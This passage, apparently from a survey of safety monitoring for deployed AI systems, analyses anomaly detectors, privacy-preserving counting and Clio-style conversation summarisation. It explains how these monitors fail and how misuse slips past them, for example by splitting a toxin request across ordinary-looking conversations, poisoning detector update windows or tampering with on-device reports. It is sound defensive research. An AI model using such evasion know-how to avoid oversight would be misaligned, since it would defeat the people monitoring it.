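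According to *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, a common control chart setting gives a false alarm about every 465 observations. At 4.3 billion messages a day, this setting would produce more than nine million false alarms daily. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of α, reducing false alarms to 1,000 a day would only lengthen the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 12 messages to about 31. But a user who sends 3.6 messages a day takes more than a week to send 31. The calculation also assumes that scores are independent.

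An alarm does not identify what changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several possibilities for a deployed model, including changes in its users, its tools, the documents it retrieves, the rules for refusing requests and the model itself.

CUSUM also needs a sound baseline, which *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found hard to obtain in long conversations. The models' performance declined from the first turn, so the baseline already included the decline. In a further test without this decline, a CUSUM rule was tuned on one model and applied unchanged to two others, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. It detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues in one and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold on another measure detected 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues that had not drifted.

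Other researchers apply CUSUM within a single text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses it to look for a sustained rise in how unpredictable each token is, which may indicate a string that an attacker has optimised to defeat a model's refusals. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to detect when a model starts making things up. A version that assumed normally distributed measurements took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, far more than the theoretical minimum, because its 33 measurements did not fit that assumption.

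### Cutting space into regions

CUSUM tracks one number at a time. An event with several measurements, such as prompt length, number of tool calls and hour of day, is a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Unusual events lie in parts of this space that contain few other events.

*Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data* (Tan, Ting and Liu, 2011) introduced half-space trees, which divide the space of possible events before any data arrive. Each tree picks a dimension at random, cuts the space in half across it, and repeats this within each half, down to 15 levels. The paper uses 25 trees with randomly shifted boundaries. The algorithm counts how many events in each batch of 250 fall into each region, then uses those counts to score the next batch. A new event moves down each tree until it reaches the bottom or a region with a count of at most 25. Its score from that tree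 is the region's count multiplied by 2 to the power of the depth, which corrects for the region's size. An event that stops at depth 3 in a region with a count of 2 scores 2 × 8 = 16, while one that stops at depth 10 in a region with a count of 20 scores 20 × 1,024 = 20,480. Low totals across the trees indicate unusual events.

Updating the counts regularly matters when traffic changes. Tan and colleagues joined two sets of network connections from KDD Cup 99, a 1999 data-mining contest, with mail traffic first and web traffic second. Attacks made up 0.35% of the 662,653 connections. The AUC is the probability that a random attack gets a higher anomaly score than a random harmless connection. It was 0.996 with regular updates but fell to 0.387, worse than guessing, when the counts were frozen after the first 250 events, presumably because ordinary web connections looked unusual compared with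 mail.

Even with an AUC of 0.996, on average 0.4% of harmless events rank above an attack, which in a billion interactions would be four million events to review. An attacker can also exploit the updating by filling one window with a new kind of request, which makes that request look normal in the next. ChatGPT users in mid-2025 sent 250 messages in under a hundredth of a second, so an operator would need far longer windows, or separate trees for each account.

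*Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams* (Guha, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that builds trees from a random sample of the stream, cutting the sample repeatedly until every point is separated from the others. The algorithm chooses the dimension of each cut with probability proportional to the data's range in that dimension, and chooses the position of the cut at random. A point far from the rest tends to be separated early. A point's score, called its displacement, is the number of other points that would move up a level in the tree if it were removed, averaged over many trees.

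An outlier can get a low score if the sample also contains a near-copy of it. In a sample of 256 points, a lone outlier separated by the first cut has a displacement of 255. If it has a near-copy, the first cut separates the pair from the rest and a later cut divides the two. Removing either one then moves up only the other, so each scores 1. Guha and colleagues therefore also consider removing groups of points together. Removing the pair moves up the other 254 points, and dividing by two gives each member a score of 127. This correction would help detect a jailbreak that arrives in several slightly different versions.

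The new method's way of choosing dimensions helps when most measurements are irrelevant. In one test, 10 outliers lay between two clusters of 1,000 points in 30 dimensions, only one of which separated the groups. With an isolation forest, an earlier method that picks every dimension with equal probability, between 48 and 430 points scored at least as high as the most anomalous outlier. The new method usually ranked all 10 outliers among its 20 highest-scoring points.

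They also tested both methods on seven months of New York taxi ridership, counted every half hour, with holidays, a marathon and a blizzard as the anomalies. With samples of 256 points, the random cut forest had a precision of 87% and found 44% of the anomalous half-hours, though it missed Thanksgiving. The isolation forest had a precision of 42% and found 37% of the anomalous half-hours.

### Choosing the threshold

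An anomaly score raises an alarm only when it passes a threshold. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) sets the threshold from a chosen risk q, the probability that a normal value exceeds it. The method uses the statistics of extremes, which engineers also used to decide how high to build Dutch dikes after the 1953 flood. For most distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape γ.

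Their algorithm, SPOT, first collects about 1,000 values and sets t so that 2% lie above it. It fits σ and γ to the excesses and calculates the alarm threshold

z = t + (σ/γ)((qn/N)^−γ − 1),

where n is the number of values so far and N the number above t. A later value above z triggers an alarm and stays out of the fit. A value between t and z joins the excesses, and the algorithm recalculates z.

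Suppose an operator has recorded the number of tool calls in each of a million agent sessions, 20,000 of which had more than t = 300, and wants q to be one in a million. If σ is 50 and γ is close to zero, z is about 795 calls. If γ is 0.1, z is 1,146, and if γ is −0.1, z is 614. Small errors in the estimated shape γ therefore change the threshold considerably when the operator wants very few alarms.

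Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on network traffic from August 2012. In each 50-millisecond window, they measured the share of packets that request a new connection, which rises when an attacker scans for open ports. SPOT found 86% of the malicious flows, with a false positive rate below 4%. A smaller q reduces false alarms but also the number of attacks found.

SPOT assumes the distribution stays the same. A variant, DSPOT, subtracts a moving average of recent normal values. In a test on magnetic measurements from a satellite, DSPOT's upper threshold stayed too high in the second half of the record because the algorithm retained peaks from the first half. Subtracting an average can also hide a gradual harmful change, since the average moves with it.

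### Counting similar texts

A density sketch estimates how many earlier events resemble a new one. Its design is similar to Count-Min's, but it uses locality-sensitive hash functions, which tend to give similar items the same value. For text, an operator first computes an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The angle between two vectors measures how different the texts are.

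Luo and Shrivastava's ACE draws random directions and records one bit for each, showing whether an event's vector points towards or away from it. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees agree on a bit with probability 1 − θ/180. ACE joins 15 bits to select one of 32,768 counters in an array, and does this for 50 arrays, each with its own random directions. Two texts whose vectors are 18 degrees apart share a counter in any given array with probability 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, compared with 0.003% at 90 degrees. Each event adds one to its counter in every array, and its score is the average of those counters. A low average means the stream has contained few similar events. The arrays take about 3.2 megabytes and store none of the original data.

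The ACE paper compared ACE with 11 other methods on 596,853 web connections from KDD Cup 99, 1,055 of which were attacks. Each method flagged any connection whose score was more than one standard deviation below the mean.

| Method | Flagged | Attacks found | Precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 22,160 | 406 | 1.8% | 23 |
| Local outlier factor | 13,260 | 523 | 3.9% | 1,814 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 15,432 | 365 | 2.4% | 1,484 |
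| Connectivity-based outlier factor | 20,658 | 584 | 2.8% | 2,043 |

ACE was more than 60 times as fast as any competing method, but it missed 649 attacks, and about 54 of every 55 alarms were false. Luo and Shrivastava argue that a more sophisticated algorithm can filter out the false alarms, provided there are not too many. ACE could therefore be the first stage of a cascade, but later stages could not recover the attacks it missed.

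Coleman and Shrivastava later generalised the method as RACE. *Sub-linear Memory Sketches for Near Neighbor Search on Streaming Data* (2019) describes it as a Count-Min sketch with locality-sensitive hashing. *Sublinear Sketches for Approximate Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Density Estimation* (2025) explains that RACE's error shrinks as the number of arrays grows. According to *A One-Pass Private Sketch for Most Machine Learning Tasks* (2020), RACE can estimate densities with 1% error in 4 megabytes, and operators can merge sketches from different machines.

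An error of 1% is still too large for detecting a small group in a very large stream. With 15 bits and a billion interactions, unrelated texts add about 30,500 to each counter, even if all of them lie at 90 degrees. Fifty similar jailbreaks at 18 degrees add only about 10, which is much smaller than the 1% error of 305. With 30 bits, the unrelated texts add only about 1 and the jailbreaks about 2, but the 50 arrays then take 107 gigabytes.

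### Keeping the rare items

A system can also use density estimates to choose which events to store. A uniform sample of a stream contains mostly common items. Diversity sampling keeps each item with a probability inversely related to its density, so rare items are more likely to remain.

*Frequency Moments Beyond Equality* (2026) gives an exact version. The algorithm assigns each arriving item a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the item in the sample as long as this number is at most λ/D, where λ is a constant and D is the item's total similarity to all items so far. D can only grow, so a discarded item never has to return, and one pass is enough. If λ is 100, about 100 of a million identical prompts stay in the sample, while a group of 10 prompts unlike anything else stays whole.

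Geneticists face the same imbalance when a few species of bacteria supply most of the DNA in a sample. In 2022 Coleman and colleagues used a density sketch to filter streams of genetic sequences, making the filter more likely to keep sequences from rare groups.

For AI traffic, the results depend heavily on how similarity is measured. If an odd prompt has an average similarity of only 0.1 to a billion others, its D is 100 million and the algorithm will almost certainly discard it. A stricter measure, such as ACE's probability of sharing a counter, lowers D but also makes more texts count as rare. If ten million of a day's interactions resemble no others, the sample keeps all ten million, and reviewers still have to find the dangerous ones among them.

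Memory is a smaller obstacle. *Optimal Passes and Perfect Sampling for Similarity Graph Statistics* (2026) proves that a closely related form of sampling needs at least on the order of √n bits of memory for n items. Ignoring constants, that is only about 32,000 bits for a billion items.

### The dispute over benchmarks

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), Wu and Keogh questioned much of the evidence for detectors of this kind. They examined popular collections of time series from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others, and concluded that most of the series had at least one of four flaws. Some anomalies were so obvious that a single line of code could find them. Others were unrealistically dense, wrongly labelled, or clustered at the end of the series, where a detector could score well by guessing. They argued that much of the apparent progress might be an illusion.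 Guha and colleagues took their taxi labels from Numenta's benchmark, one of the collections Wu and Keogh examined.

*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) agrees that most popular data sets are unsuitable, but partly defends placing anomalies near the end of a series. Machines usually work normally before they fail, so this order may be inherent to the task. *PaAno* (2026) repeats the complaint about labels and adds that limiting each series to one anomaly is also unrealistic. The second objection applies to the archive Wu and Keogh offered as a replacement, which has exactly one anomaly per series.

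PaAno also drops point adjustment, a scoring rule that credits a detector with finding a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point in that stretch. Under this rule, a detector that flags 1% of points at random would almost always get full credit for a stretch of 1,000 points.

The traffic in KDD Cup 99 is simulated, and results depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data and score the methods. Half-space trees reached an AUC of 0.996 on web connections described by 3 measurements, while none of the 12 methods Luo and Shrivastava tested found more than 55% of the attacks in a version with 36 measurements. Attacks are also far too common in these tests. The rarest in Tan and colleagues' data made up 0.03% of connections, 3,000 times the share of dangerous interactions in the earlier example of 100 in a billion.

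### Tests on text and agents

Newer benchmarks are closer to AI traffic. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tests anomaly detectors on embeddings from older and newer language models, using news, social media and scientific publications. *TAD-Bench* (2025) includes spam, fake news and offensive language. Success on such data shows that a detector can separate known categories of text, but not that it can pick out one dangerous request from millions of harmless requests on new subjects.

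For agents, the order of actions matters as well as the wording. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that isolation forests were fast but missed differences in the meaning of agents' plans. Language models acting as judges reached F1 scores (which combine precision and sensitivity) of up to 0.95, but took 556 to 734 milliseconds. A small detector trained for the task took 32 milliseconds and scored 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic data. If half the test cases are anomalous, a detector with 94% precision and 94% sensitivity has a false positive rate of 6%, which is far too high for a large deployment.

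*TrajAD* (2026) creates anomalies by altering a step in a correct agent run and completing the run from there. Its detector checks each step and can stop the agent before the next one. General-purpose language models struggled to tell the altered runs from normal ones, and the specialised detector did better. These anomalies are procedural errors, and an agent that follows a sensible procedure to steal data might make none.

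### Unusual and dangerous in practice

In the taxi experiment, flagging the New York marathon counts as a success, although nothing was wrong that day. Many events affect AI traffic in the same way, such as the start of a school term or an update that changes how a model calls its tools. Each can produce millions of unusual interactions at once, and the operator cannot simply ignore them, because misuse may change at the same time.

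In Luo and Shrivastava's results, the local outlier factor had the highest precision. It flagged 50% of attacks and 2.1% of harmless connections, so an alarm multiplied the odds of an attack by about 23. With the same multiplier and 100 dangerous interactions in a billion, only about one alarm in 430,000 would be real. A stricter threshold might improve this ratio, but it would miss at least half the attacks, because the looser threshold already did.

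A careful person can make a dangerous request look ordinary. Someone who wants to make a toxin can ask about purification, storage and equipment in separate conversations, using the vocabulary of a chemistry student. Half-space trees, random cut forests and density sketches all give each question a normal score, because it lies among thousands of similar ones. More data makes this worse, because it adds more chemistry students' questions to the same region. Misbehaviour that a model has shown since its release also looks normal, because it is part of the traffic from which the detector learns what is normal.

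The assumption holds better in a narrow stream. An agent that reconciles invoices every night should contact the same few servers, so its first connection to an unknown address deserves attention even if millions of other agents use that address. The operator can keep a separate baseline for each such agent, which removes most of the harmless variety found across the whole deployment. A general chatbot account rarely has such a stable routine, and a new account has no history to compare against.

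## Counting across users without seeing their data, from 2014

The counters and detectors described so far work on events that the operator can read. When a model runs on a user's phone, or a customer runs an agent on its own servers and keeps the logs, the operator cannot read the events but may still want to know how often the model fails or which jailbreaks are spreading. Browser and phone makers faced this problem earlier, when they wanted to know which websites crashed their software without collecting people's browsing histories. From 2014 they deployed methods that produce totals over millions of users while hiding each user's contribution. These methods work well for common behaviour, but the privacy guarantee behind most of them limits how well they can detect rare behaviour, and no algorithm can remove that limit.

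### Limiting the effect of one record

The guarantee is differential privacy, which means that adding or changing one record barely alters the probabilities of a system's outputs. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Two databases D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

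P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The parameter δ allows for rare failures of the guarantee, and designers set it very low. If δ is zero, one record can raise the probability of an output by at most 11% when ε is 0.1, a factor of 2.7 when ε is 1, and a factor of 55 when ε is 4.

The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one conversation, the system may still reveal that somebody had hundreds of conversations about the same thing. If a record is everything a user has ever sent, the guarantee covers that too. The guarantee also weakens with each question the system answers about the same data. In the simplest accounting, answering k questions with parameter ε each gives a combined parameter of kε. Kairouz and colleagues worked out the exact loss, which is smaller than this if we accept a slightly larger δ.

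In central differential privacy, a trusted organisation holds the raw data and adds noise to the results it releases. In local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its own data before sending anything, so the server never receives the true values.

### Randomised response and RAPPOR

The local form grew out of a survey technique from the 1960s called randomised response. Suppose a survey asks people whether they belong to the Communist Party. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A member then says "yes" with probability 75% and a non-member with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If a share Y of answers is "yes", the true share of members is about 2(Y − 0.25), so 30% "yes" answers would suggest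 that 10% of respondents are members.

The protection fails if the survey keeps asking. When somebody answers 100 times and says "yes" 75 times, the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 10⁻²⁴. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, solved this problem and extended the technique to text, such as the address of a browser's homepage. Each device takes three steps:

1. It hashes the address to a few positions in a row of bits and sets those bits to 1.
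2. It randomises every bit once, stores the result, and reuses it whenever it reports the same address.
3. It randomises the stored bits again for each report, which makes it hard to track the device by its pattern of bits.

Google used RAPPOR in its Chrome browser to look for malicious software that changes people's homepages. With the settings Google chose, a device reported a 1 with 66% probability at the positions belonging to its homepage and 59% at all others. One report reveals very little, but the difference becomes measurable across about 14 million users. The server tests a list of candidate addresses against the totals. It can repeat the test on old reports when somebody learns of a new malicious site, so the company doesn't need to know which addresses to look for before it collects the reports.

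The analysis could find a homepage only if at least 14,000 browsers shared it, so it would have missed malware that had hijacked 5,000 browsers. It detected fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses. In another experiment, on 10,133 Windows computers, Erlingsson and colleagues found a malicious program, BADAPPLE.COM, but it was common, making up an estimated 2.6% of the reports, about as much as the Windows disk defragmenter.

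### Apple's private sketch

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, from 2017, describes a system the company had deployed to hundreds of millions of users. The system counts emoji, for example, with a noisy variant of the Count-Min sketch. A device picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random and uses it to map the emoji to a position in a row of 1,024 bits. It marks that position, flips each bit with 12% probability, and sends the row to the server with the hash function's number. The server adds up the rows for each hash function and corrects for the expected number of flips. To estimate an emoji's count, it averages over all the hash functions, because the noise can raise or lower any single counter.

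Apple used another method to discover words missing from its dictionaries. Besides the noisy word, the device sends a noisy fragment of it with a short hash of the whole word attached. If a word is popular, so are its fragments, and the server can join popular fragments that carry the same hash. A word that only a few people type has no popular fragments of its own, so the server can't reassemble it.

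Emoji reports have an ε of 4, which is weak protection by the standards of the theory. Even so, the error formula in the full version of Apple's paper implies that an emoji's estimated count has a standard deviation of about 13,500 for a billion reports, if no single emoji dominates. Apple also removes device identifiers and network addresses, separates reports from the same device, and shows its staff only counts above a threshold. These precautions make it impossible to notice that 50 strange reports came from one person.

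### The noise in a billion reports

For a yes-or-no question, the best form of randomised response has each device tell the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% when ε is 1. After the server corrects for the false answers, its estimate of the number of true "yes" answers among N reports has a standard deviation of

√N · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1).

With a billion reports and an ε of 1, the standard deviation is about 30,000. If each report records whether an interaction was dangerous, and 3,000 were, those 3,000 shift the estimate by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from noise. An alarm with a one-in-a-million chance of sounding falsely needs a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the expected value, or about 144,000 interactions. A behaviour that occurred that often would trigger the alarm only half the time.

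Larger deployments make this worse, because the noise grows with √N even if the number of dangerous events stays the same. Five thousand cases are more than five standard deviations above the noise among a million reports, but only a sixth of a standard deviation among a billion. Erlingsson and colleagues give similar figures for text. To be found, a string must make up 1% of a million reports, 0.1% of 100 million, or 0.01% of ten billion, so the number of copies needed rises from 10,000 to a million.

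An operator can reduce the noise by counting within a smaller group, such as the users of one tool, if it knows which group to examine and doesn't have to keep group membership secret.

Slow changes in common behaviour are much easier to measure. The coding agent in the earlier example went from asking permission in 98% of cases to 91%. With an ε of 1 and only 10,000 reports each from before and after the change, the noise in each percentage is about one point, so the seven-point fall would be clear.

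### Totals from secret shares

Local noise is so large because each device has to protect its own data separately. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) avoids this noise by splitting each value among several servers. In the simplest version, each device holds a 0 or a 1, and the servers agree on a prime number larger than the number of devices. The device splits its value into random shares that add up to that value, ignoring multiples of the prime, and sends one share to each server.

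With two servers and the prime 101, three devices might send these shares:

| Device's value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 65 |
| 0 | 80 | 21 |
| 1 | 12 | 90 |
| Total, ignoring multiples of 101 | 28 | 75 |

Each share looks like a random number to the server that receives it. But 28 and 75 add up to 103, and subtracting 101 leaves the correct total of 2. The full system also lets the servers check that the hidden value is a 0 or a 1, so a device can't distort the total by sending shares that add up to 50.

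The total is exact, so a single dangerous interaction among a billion changes it from 0 to 1. The operator would learn that the interaction had happened, but not where or to whom. An exact total can also expose someone. If an attacker submits 999 of the 1,000 reports in a batch, they can subtract their own values from the total to find the last one. To prevent this, the servers can add noise to the total, which gives differential privacy with far less loss of accuracy than local noise.

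| Method, for a billion reports at ε = 1 | Who could see a user's true value | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Local noise | Nobody but the user | 30,000 |
| Secret shares, noise from both servers | The two servers, if they collude | 2 |
| Central noise | The operator | 1.4 |

The validity check does not verify that a report is true. If a monitor on someone's phone has to report that its owner asked for a nerve agent, the owner has a strong reason to tamper with it so that it sends a 0. Private totals are therefore more useful for counting failures of the model itself, which users have no reason to hide.

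### Finding popular strings

Prio can count answers to a fixed question, but an operator may not know which strings to count. *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (Boneh, Boyle and colleagues, 2020) introduced Poplar, which finds every string that more than t devices hold. Two servers work through the strings one bit at a time. First they learn how many strings begin with 0 and how many with 1. They drop any prefix that is too rare, extend the others by one bit, and count again. A string that only one device holds drops out once too few other strings share its prefix, so the servers never learn the rest of it. They learn some prefix counts, but nothing that connects a string to a device.

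In a test with 400,000 devices and 256-bit strings, the servers took 54 minutes to find every string held by more than 400 of the devices (0.1%). Lowering the threshold takes more work because the number of cryptographic operations is inversely proportional to it. If the running time grew at the same rate, finding strings held by only one device would take about 15 days, and it would also defeat the purpose of the system.

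Boneh and colleagues offer a simpler protocol for known strings, in which the servers keep a secret list and learn how many devices hold each string on it. Their example is a browser maker that suspects certain sites of hijacking homepages and doesn't want to alert them. An AI company could use the same protocol to count the devices that hold a known jailbreak, however few there were. The counts are exact without added noise. Differential privacy introduces an error on the order of 1/ε, compared with √C/ε for randomised response across C devices.

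### Deployment and standards

According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau routinely use differential privacy, but a lack of standards made it harder to adopt. In March 2025, NIST published final advice on how to judge vendors' claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at AI companies have also applied related ideas to summaries of conversations, in systems such as Clio and Urania.

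Standards for secret-shared totals are nearly finished. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026) specifies versions of both Prio and Poplar. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how devices and servers exchange the shares. That document reached its twentieth draft in October 2026, almost three years after the working group had planned to submit it for publication. It makes differential privacy optional and requires a minimum number of reports in each batch, but whoever runs the system chooses the minimum. The minimum applies to the total number of reports, so a large batch with a single "yes" still passes.

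### Why one record cannot set off a private alarm

The definition of differential privacy limits how well any system that satisfies it can detect a single dangerous interaction, even when the central noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4.

Let D be a day's data without a certain dangerous record, and D′ the same data with it. The system reads the data and either sounds an alarm or doesn't. Let f be the probability of a false alarm on D. Since an alarm is one of the system's outputs, the definition applies to it directly:

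P(alarm on D′) ≤ e^ε · f + δ.

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) states the same limit in terms of missed detections. If ε is 1, the false alarm probability is one in a million, and δ is one in a billion, the chance of an alarm when the dangerous record is present is at most 2.719 in a million. Accepting a false alarm on 1% of days would raise this maximum only to 2.7%. The limit holds for every possible algorithm, even one that contains a perfect monitor, because the noise must also hide the monitor's output.

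Several dangerous records can do more. Adding them one at a time applies the definition repeatedly, so each record multiplies the limit by about e. After 13 records the limit is 44%, and at 14 this calculation gives a number above 1, which no longer rules anything out. The definition also applies to the chance of no alarm, which can fall by at most a factor of about e with each record. Combining the two gives these limits:

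| Dangerous records | Highest possible chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 44% |
| 14 | 79% |
| 17 | 99% |

Reliable detection therefore takes about 14 records, compared with well over 100,000 under local privacy. If each conversation is a record, one user with 14 dangerous conversations could trigger the alarm. But if a record covers a user's whole history, it takes 14 different users, and a single offender stays hidden however active they are.

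A weaker privacy guarantee allows earlier detection. With an ε of 4, four records are enough to set off the alarm. Asking 14 questions about the same data at an ε of 1 each gives a combined ε of 14 in the simplest accounting. Even one record could then set off the alarm, but an ε that large guarantees almost no privacy.

A similar calculation applies when an operator wants to publish a list of strings that it didn't know beforehand, such as new jailbreaks. A string that nobody sent can't appear on the list, so a string that one user sent can appear with probability at most δ. With the same parameters, the limit is 28% for a string sent by 20 users and 74% for one sent by 21. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) studies the best possible release rules under a related version of the guarantee.

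Limiting memory makes private counting harder still. *Differentially Private L_2-Heavy Hitters in the Sliding Window Model* (Blocki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combines central privacy with small sketches of recent events. Its method looks for keys whose count is at least α times the square root of the sum of all squared counts. In a window of a billion events with different keys, an α of 0.1 sets the threshold at about 3,200 occurrences. At this setting the paper's theorem requires an ε of more than 600, which offers no real privacy. Practical versions may do better than the proof guarantees.

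### Alerts outside the guarantee

Researchers recognised early that privacy and anomaly detection conflict. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls them "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and proposes releasing noisy counts of outliers instead of identifying them. *DPOAD* (2022) reports that earlier work on private anomaly detection relied on relaxed definitions of privacy, which generally suited only limited cases.

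An AI company could work around the detection limit without changing the definition of differential privacy, because the guarantee covers only what a system releases. The company could publish differentially private statistics and separately send a flagged conversation to a few reviewers who are bound to secrecy. Anyone who sees only the statistics learns almost nothing about that conversation, and the alert can respond to a single record because it is not part of the release. However, the reviewers see the full conversation, so the arrangement as a whole is not differentially private.

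This works only if the operator has the raw text. Under local privacy, the server has nothing for a reviewer to read. Under secret sharing, the two servers would have to combine their shares, which would break the privacy promise made to users, and even then they might recover only a 0 or a 1. Acting on an alert can also reveal it. If the operator closes an account minutes after a message, the account's owner can guess why, and so can anyone else who knew about the message.

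### Protecting most people while searching for a few

In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) assume that outsiders can observe such consequences and ask what can still be protected. They divide a population into targeted people, such as terrorists, and protected people, meaning everyone else. The organisation doing the search doesn't know at first who belongs to which group. It can find out by investigating a person, but it can investigate only a limited number of people. The private data are people's contacts.

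Their definition changes which databases count as neighbours. Two networks are neighbours if they have the same targeted and protected people and differ only in the contacts of one protected person. The output may then depend heavily on contacts between targeted people, but hardly at all on any protected person's contacts.

The search starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of each target it finds, until it has checked all of those contacts. It adds no noise at this stage. To find a separate group, the algorithm scores everyone not yet investigated on closeness to the known targets, such as by counting the short chains of contacts that link them to those targets. It adds random noise to each score, in proportion to how much one protected person could change a targeted person's score, and investigates people in order of their noisy scores. It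 publishes only the targets it finds. In experiments on two large social networks, it found almost as many targets as a search without noise.

For an AI company, a known target could be an account caught running a fraud, and the contacts could be payment cards or network addresses it shares with other accounts. To investigate an account, the company would have someone read its conversations. The method could uncover the rest of a fraud ring without revealing which harmless customers shared an address with it. It would be much less useful against a person who acts alone and makes one dangerous request, because that person's account has no particular connection to any known offender.

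The main objection is that this approach requires users to trust the operator. Kearns and colleagues assume that the searching organisation has direct access to the whole network, so the protection applies against people who see the results, not against the organisation itself. A company running a chatbot in the cloud may need little new access, since it already receives every prompt, but it would have to keep records that link accounts and let staff read innocent people's conversations. For a model that runs on a phone, the company would have to collect the data that RAPPOR and Prio were designed to keep from it. Users would also have to trust the company's choice of targets, because the definition doesn't protect targeted people or limit who can be targeted. A search for journalists' sources could satisfy it just as well as a search for people making weapons.

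## Summarising conversations with language models, from 2024

Private counting works best when an operator already knows what to count. It can show how many phones hold a certain jailbreak, but it won't reveal that people have started using a chatbot for a kind of fraud nobody had thought of. Discovering that requires reading the conversations, and from 2024 AI companies began using language models to do so. The models summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and describe each group, so that staff can survey millions of conversations without opening them. This can find behaviour that nobody defined in advance if enough people engage in it, but it is poorly suited to finding a single catastrophic conversation because nearly every step favours common behaviour.

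### From a conversation to a labelled group

The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to study its own traffic. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Clio draws a random sample of conversations. The paper's main analyses used between 500,000 and 2.3 million.
2. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted and in which language. The answers, known as facets, leave out names and other identifying details. An open-ended answer has at most two sentences.
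3. An embedding model turns each summary of a user's request into a vector of 768 numbers.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.
5. Clio drops any cluster that falls below an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts.
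6. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each remaining cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart.
7. A model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

Claude also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user asked how to make a father in a modified version of Minecraft. Clio summarised this as a request for help creating a father character and put it in a cluster named "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design".

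### Accuracy and cost

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio's clusters identified the correct topic for 94% of the chats, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's reluctance to discuss such subjects explains part of the drop, because it affected the summaries and made the synthetic chats worse. Some of the harmful categories also overlapped.

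Each topic in the first test made up about a twentieth of the data. The result is good evidence that Clio can measure common uses, but it doesn't show what happens to a topic that makes up a millionth.

The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. About 10% contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The figure fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions contained any such information. The grader was also a language model, which had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

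Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about $490,000 for a billion at the same rate. Reading the conversations and writing the first summaries accounted for 92% of the cost. The estimate allows 1,000 tokens for naming each cluster, but 100 summaries of 100 tokens each would need 10,000. Correcting this would raise the total to about $76.

Prices change, so the token counts are more useful than the total cost. For 100,000 conversations, the small model reads 130 million tokens and writes 10 million. In 2024 it cost $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.25 per million written. The table shows how the estimate changes with a more expensive small model or longer conversations.

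| Assumptions | Cost per 100,000 | Cost per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 prices, 1,000 tokens per conversation | $49 | $490,000 |
| Small model at $1 read and $5 written, same length | $184 | $1.8 million |
| 2024 prices, 100,000 tokens per conversation | $2,500 | $25 million |

The last row is closer to an agent working through a large set of files. A big company could afford to summarise all its short chats, but sampling saves a significant amount of money on long agent sessions.

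### What the safety runs found

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio to enforce its rules. This version omits the aggregation thresholds and the final privacy audit, and its results can be traced to individual accounts. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a few authorised staff can see these results. These runs therefore work like the separate alerts described in the previous section.

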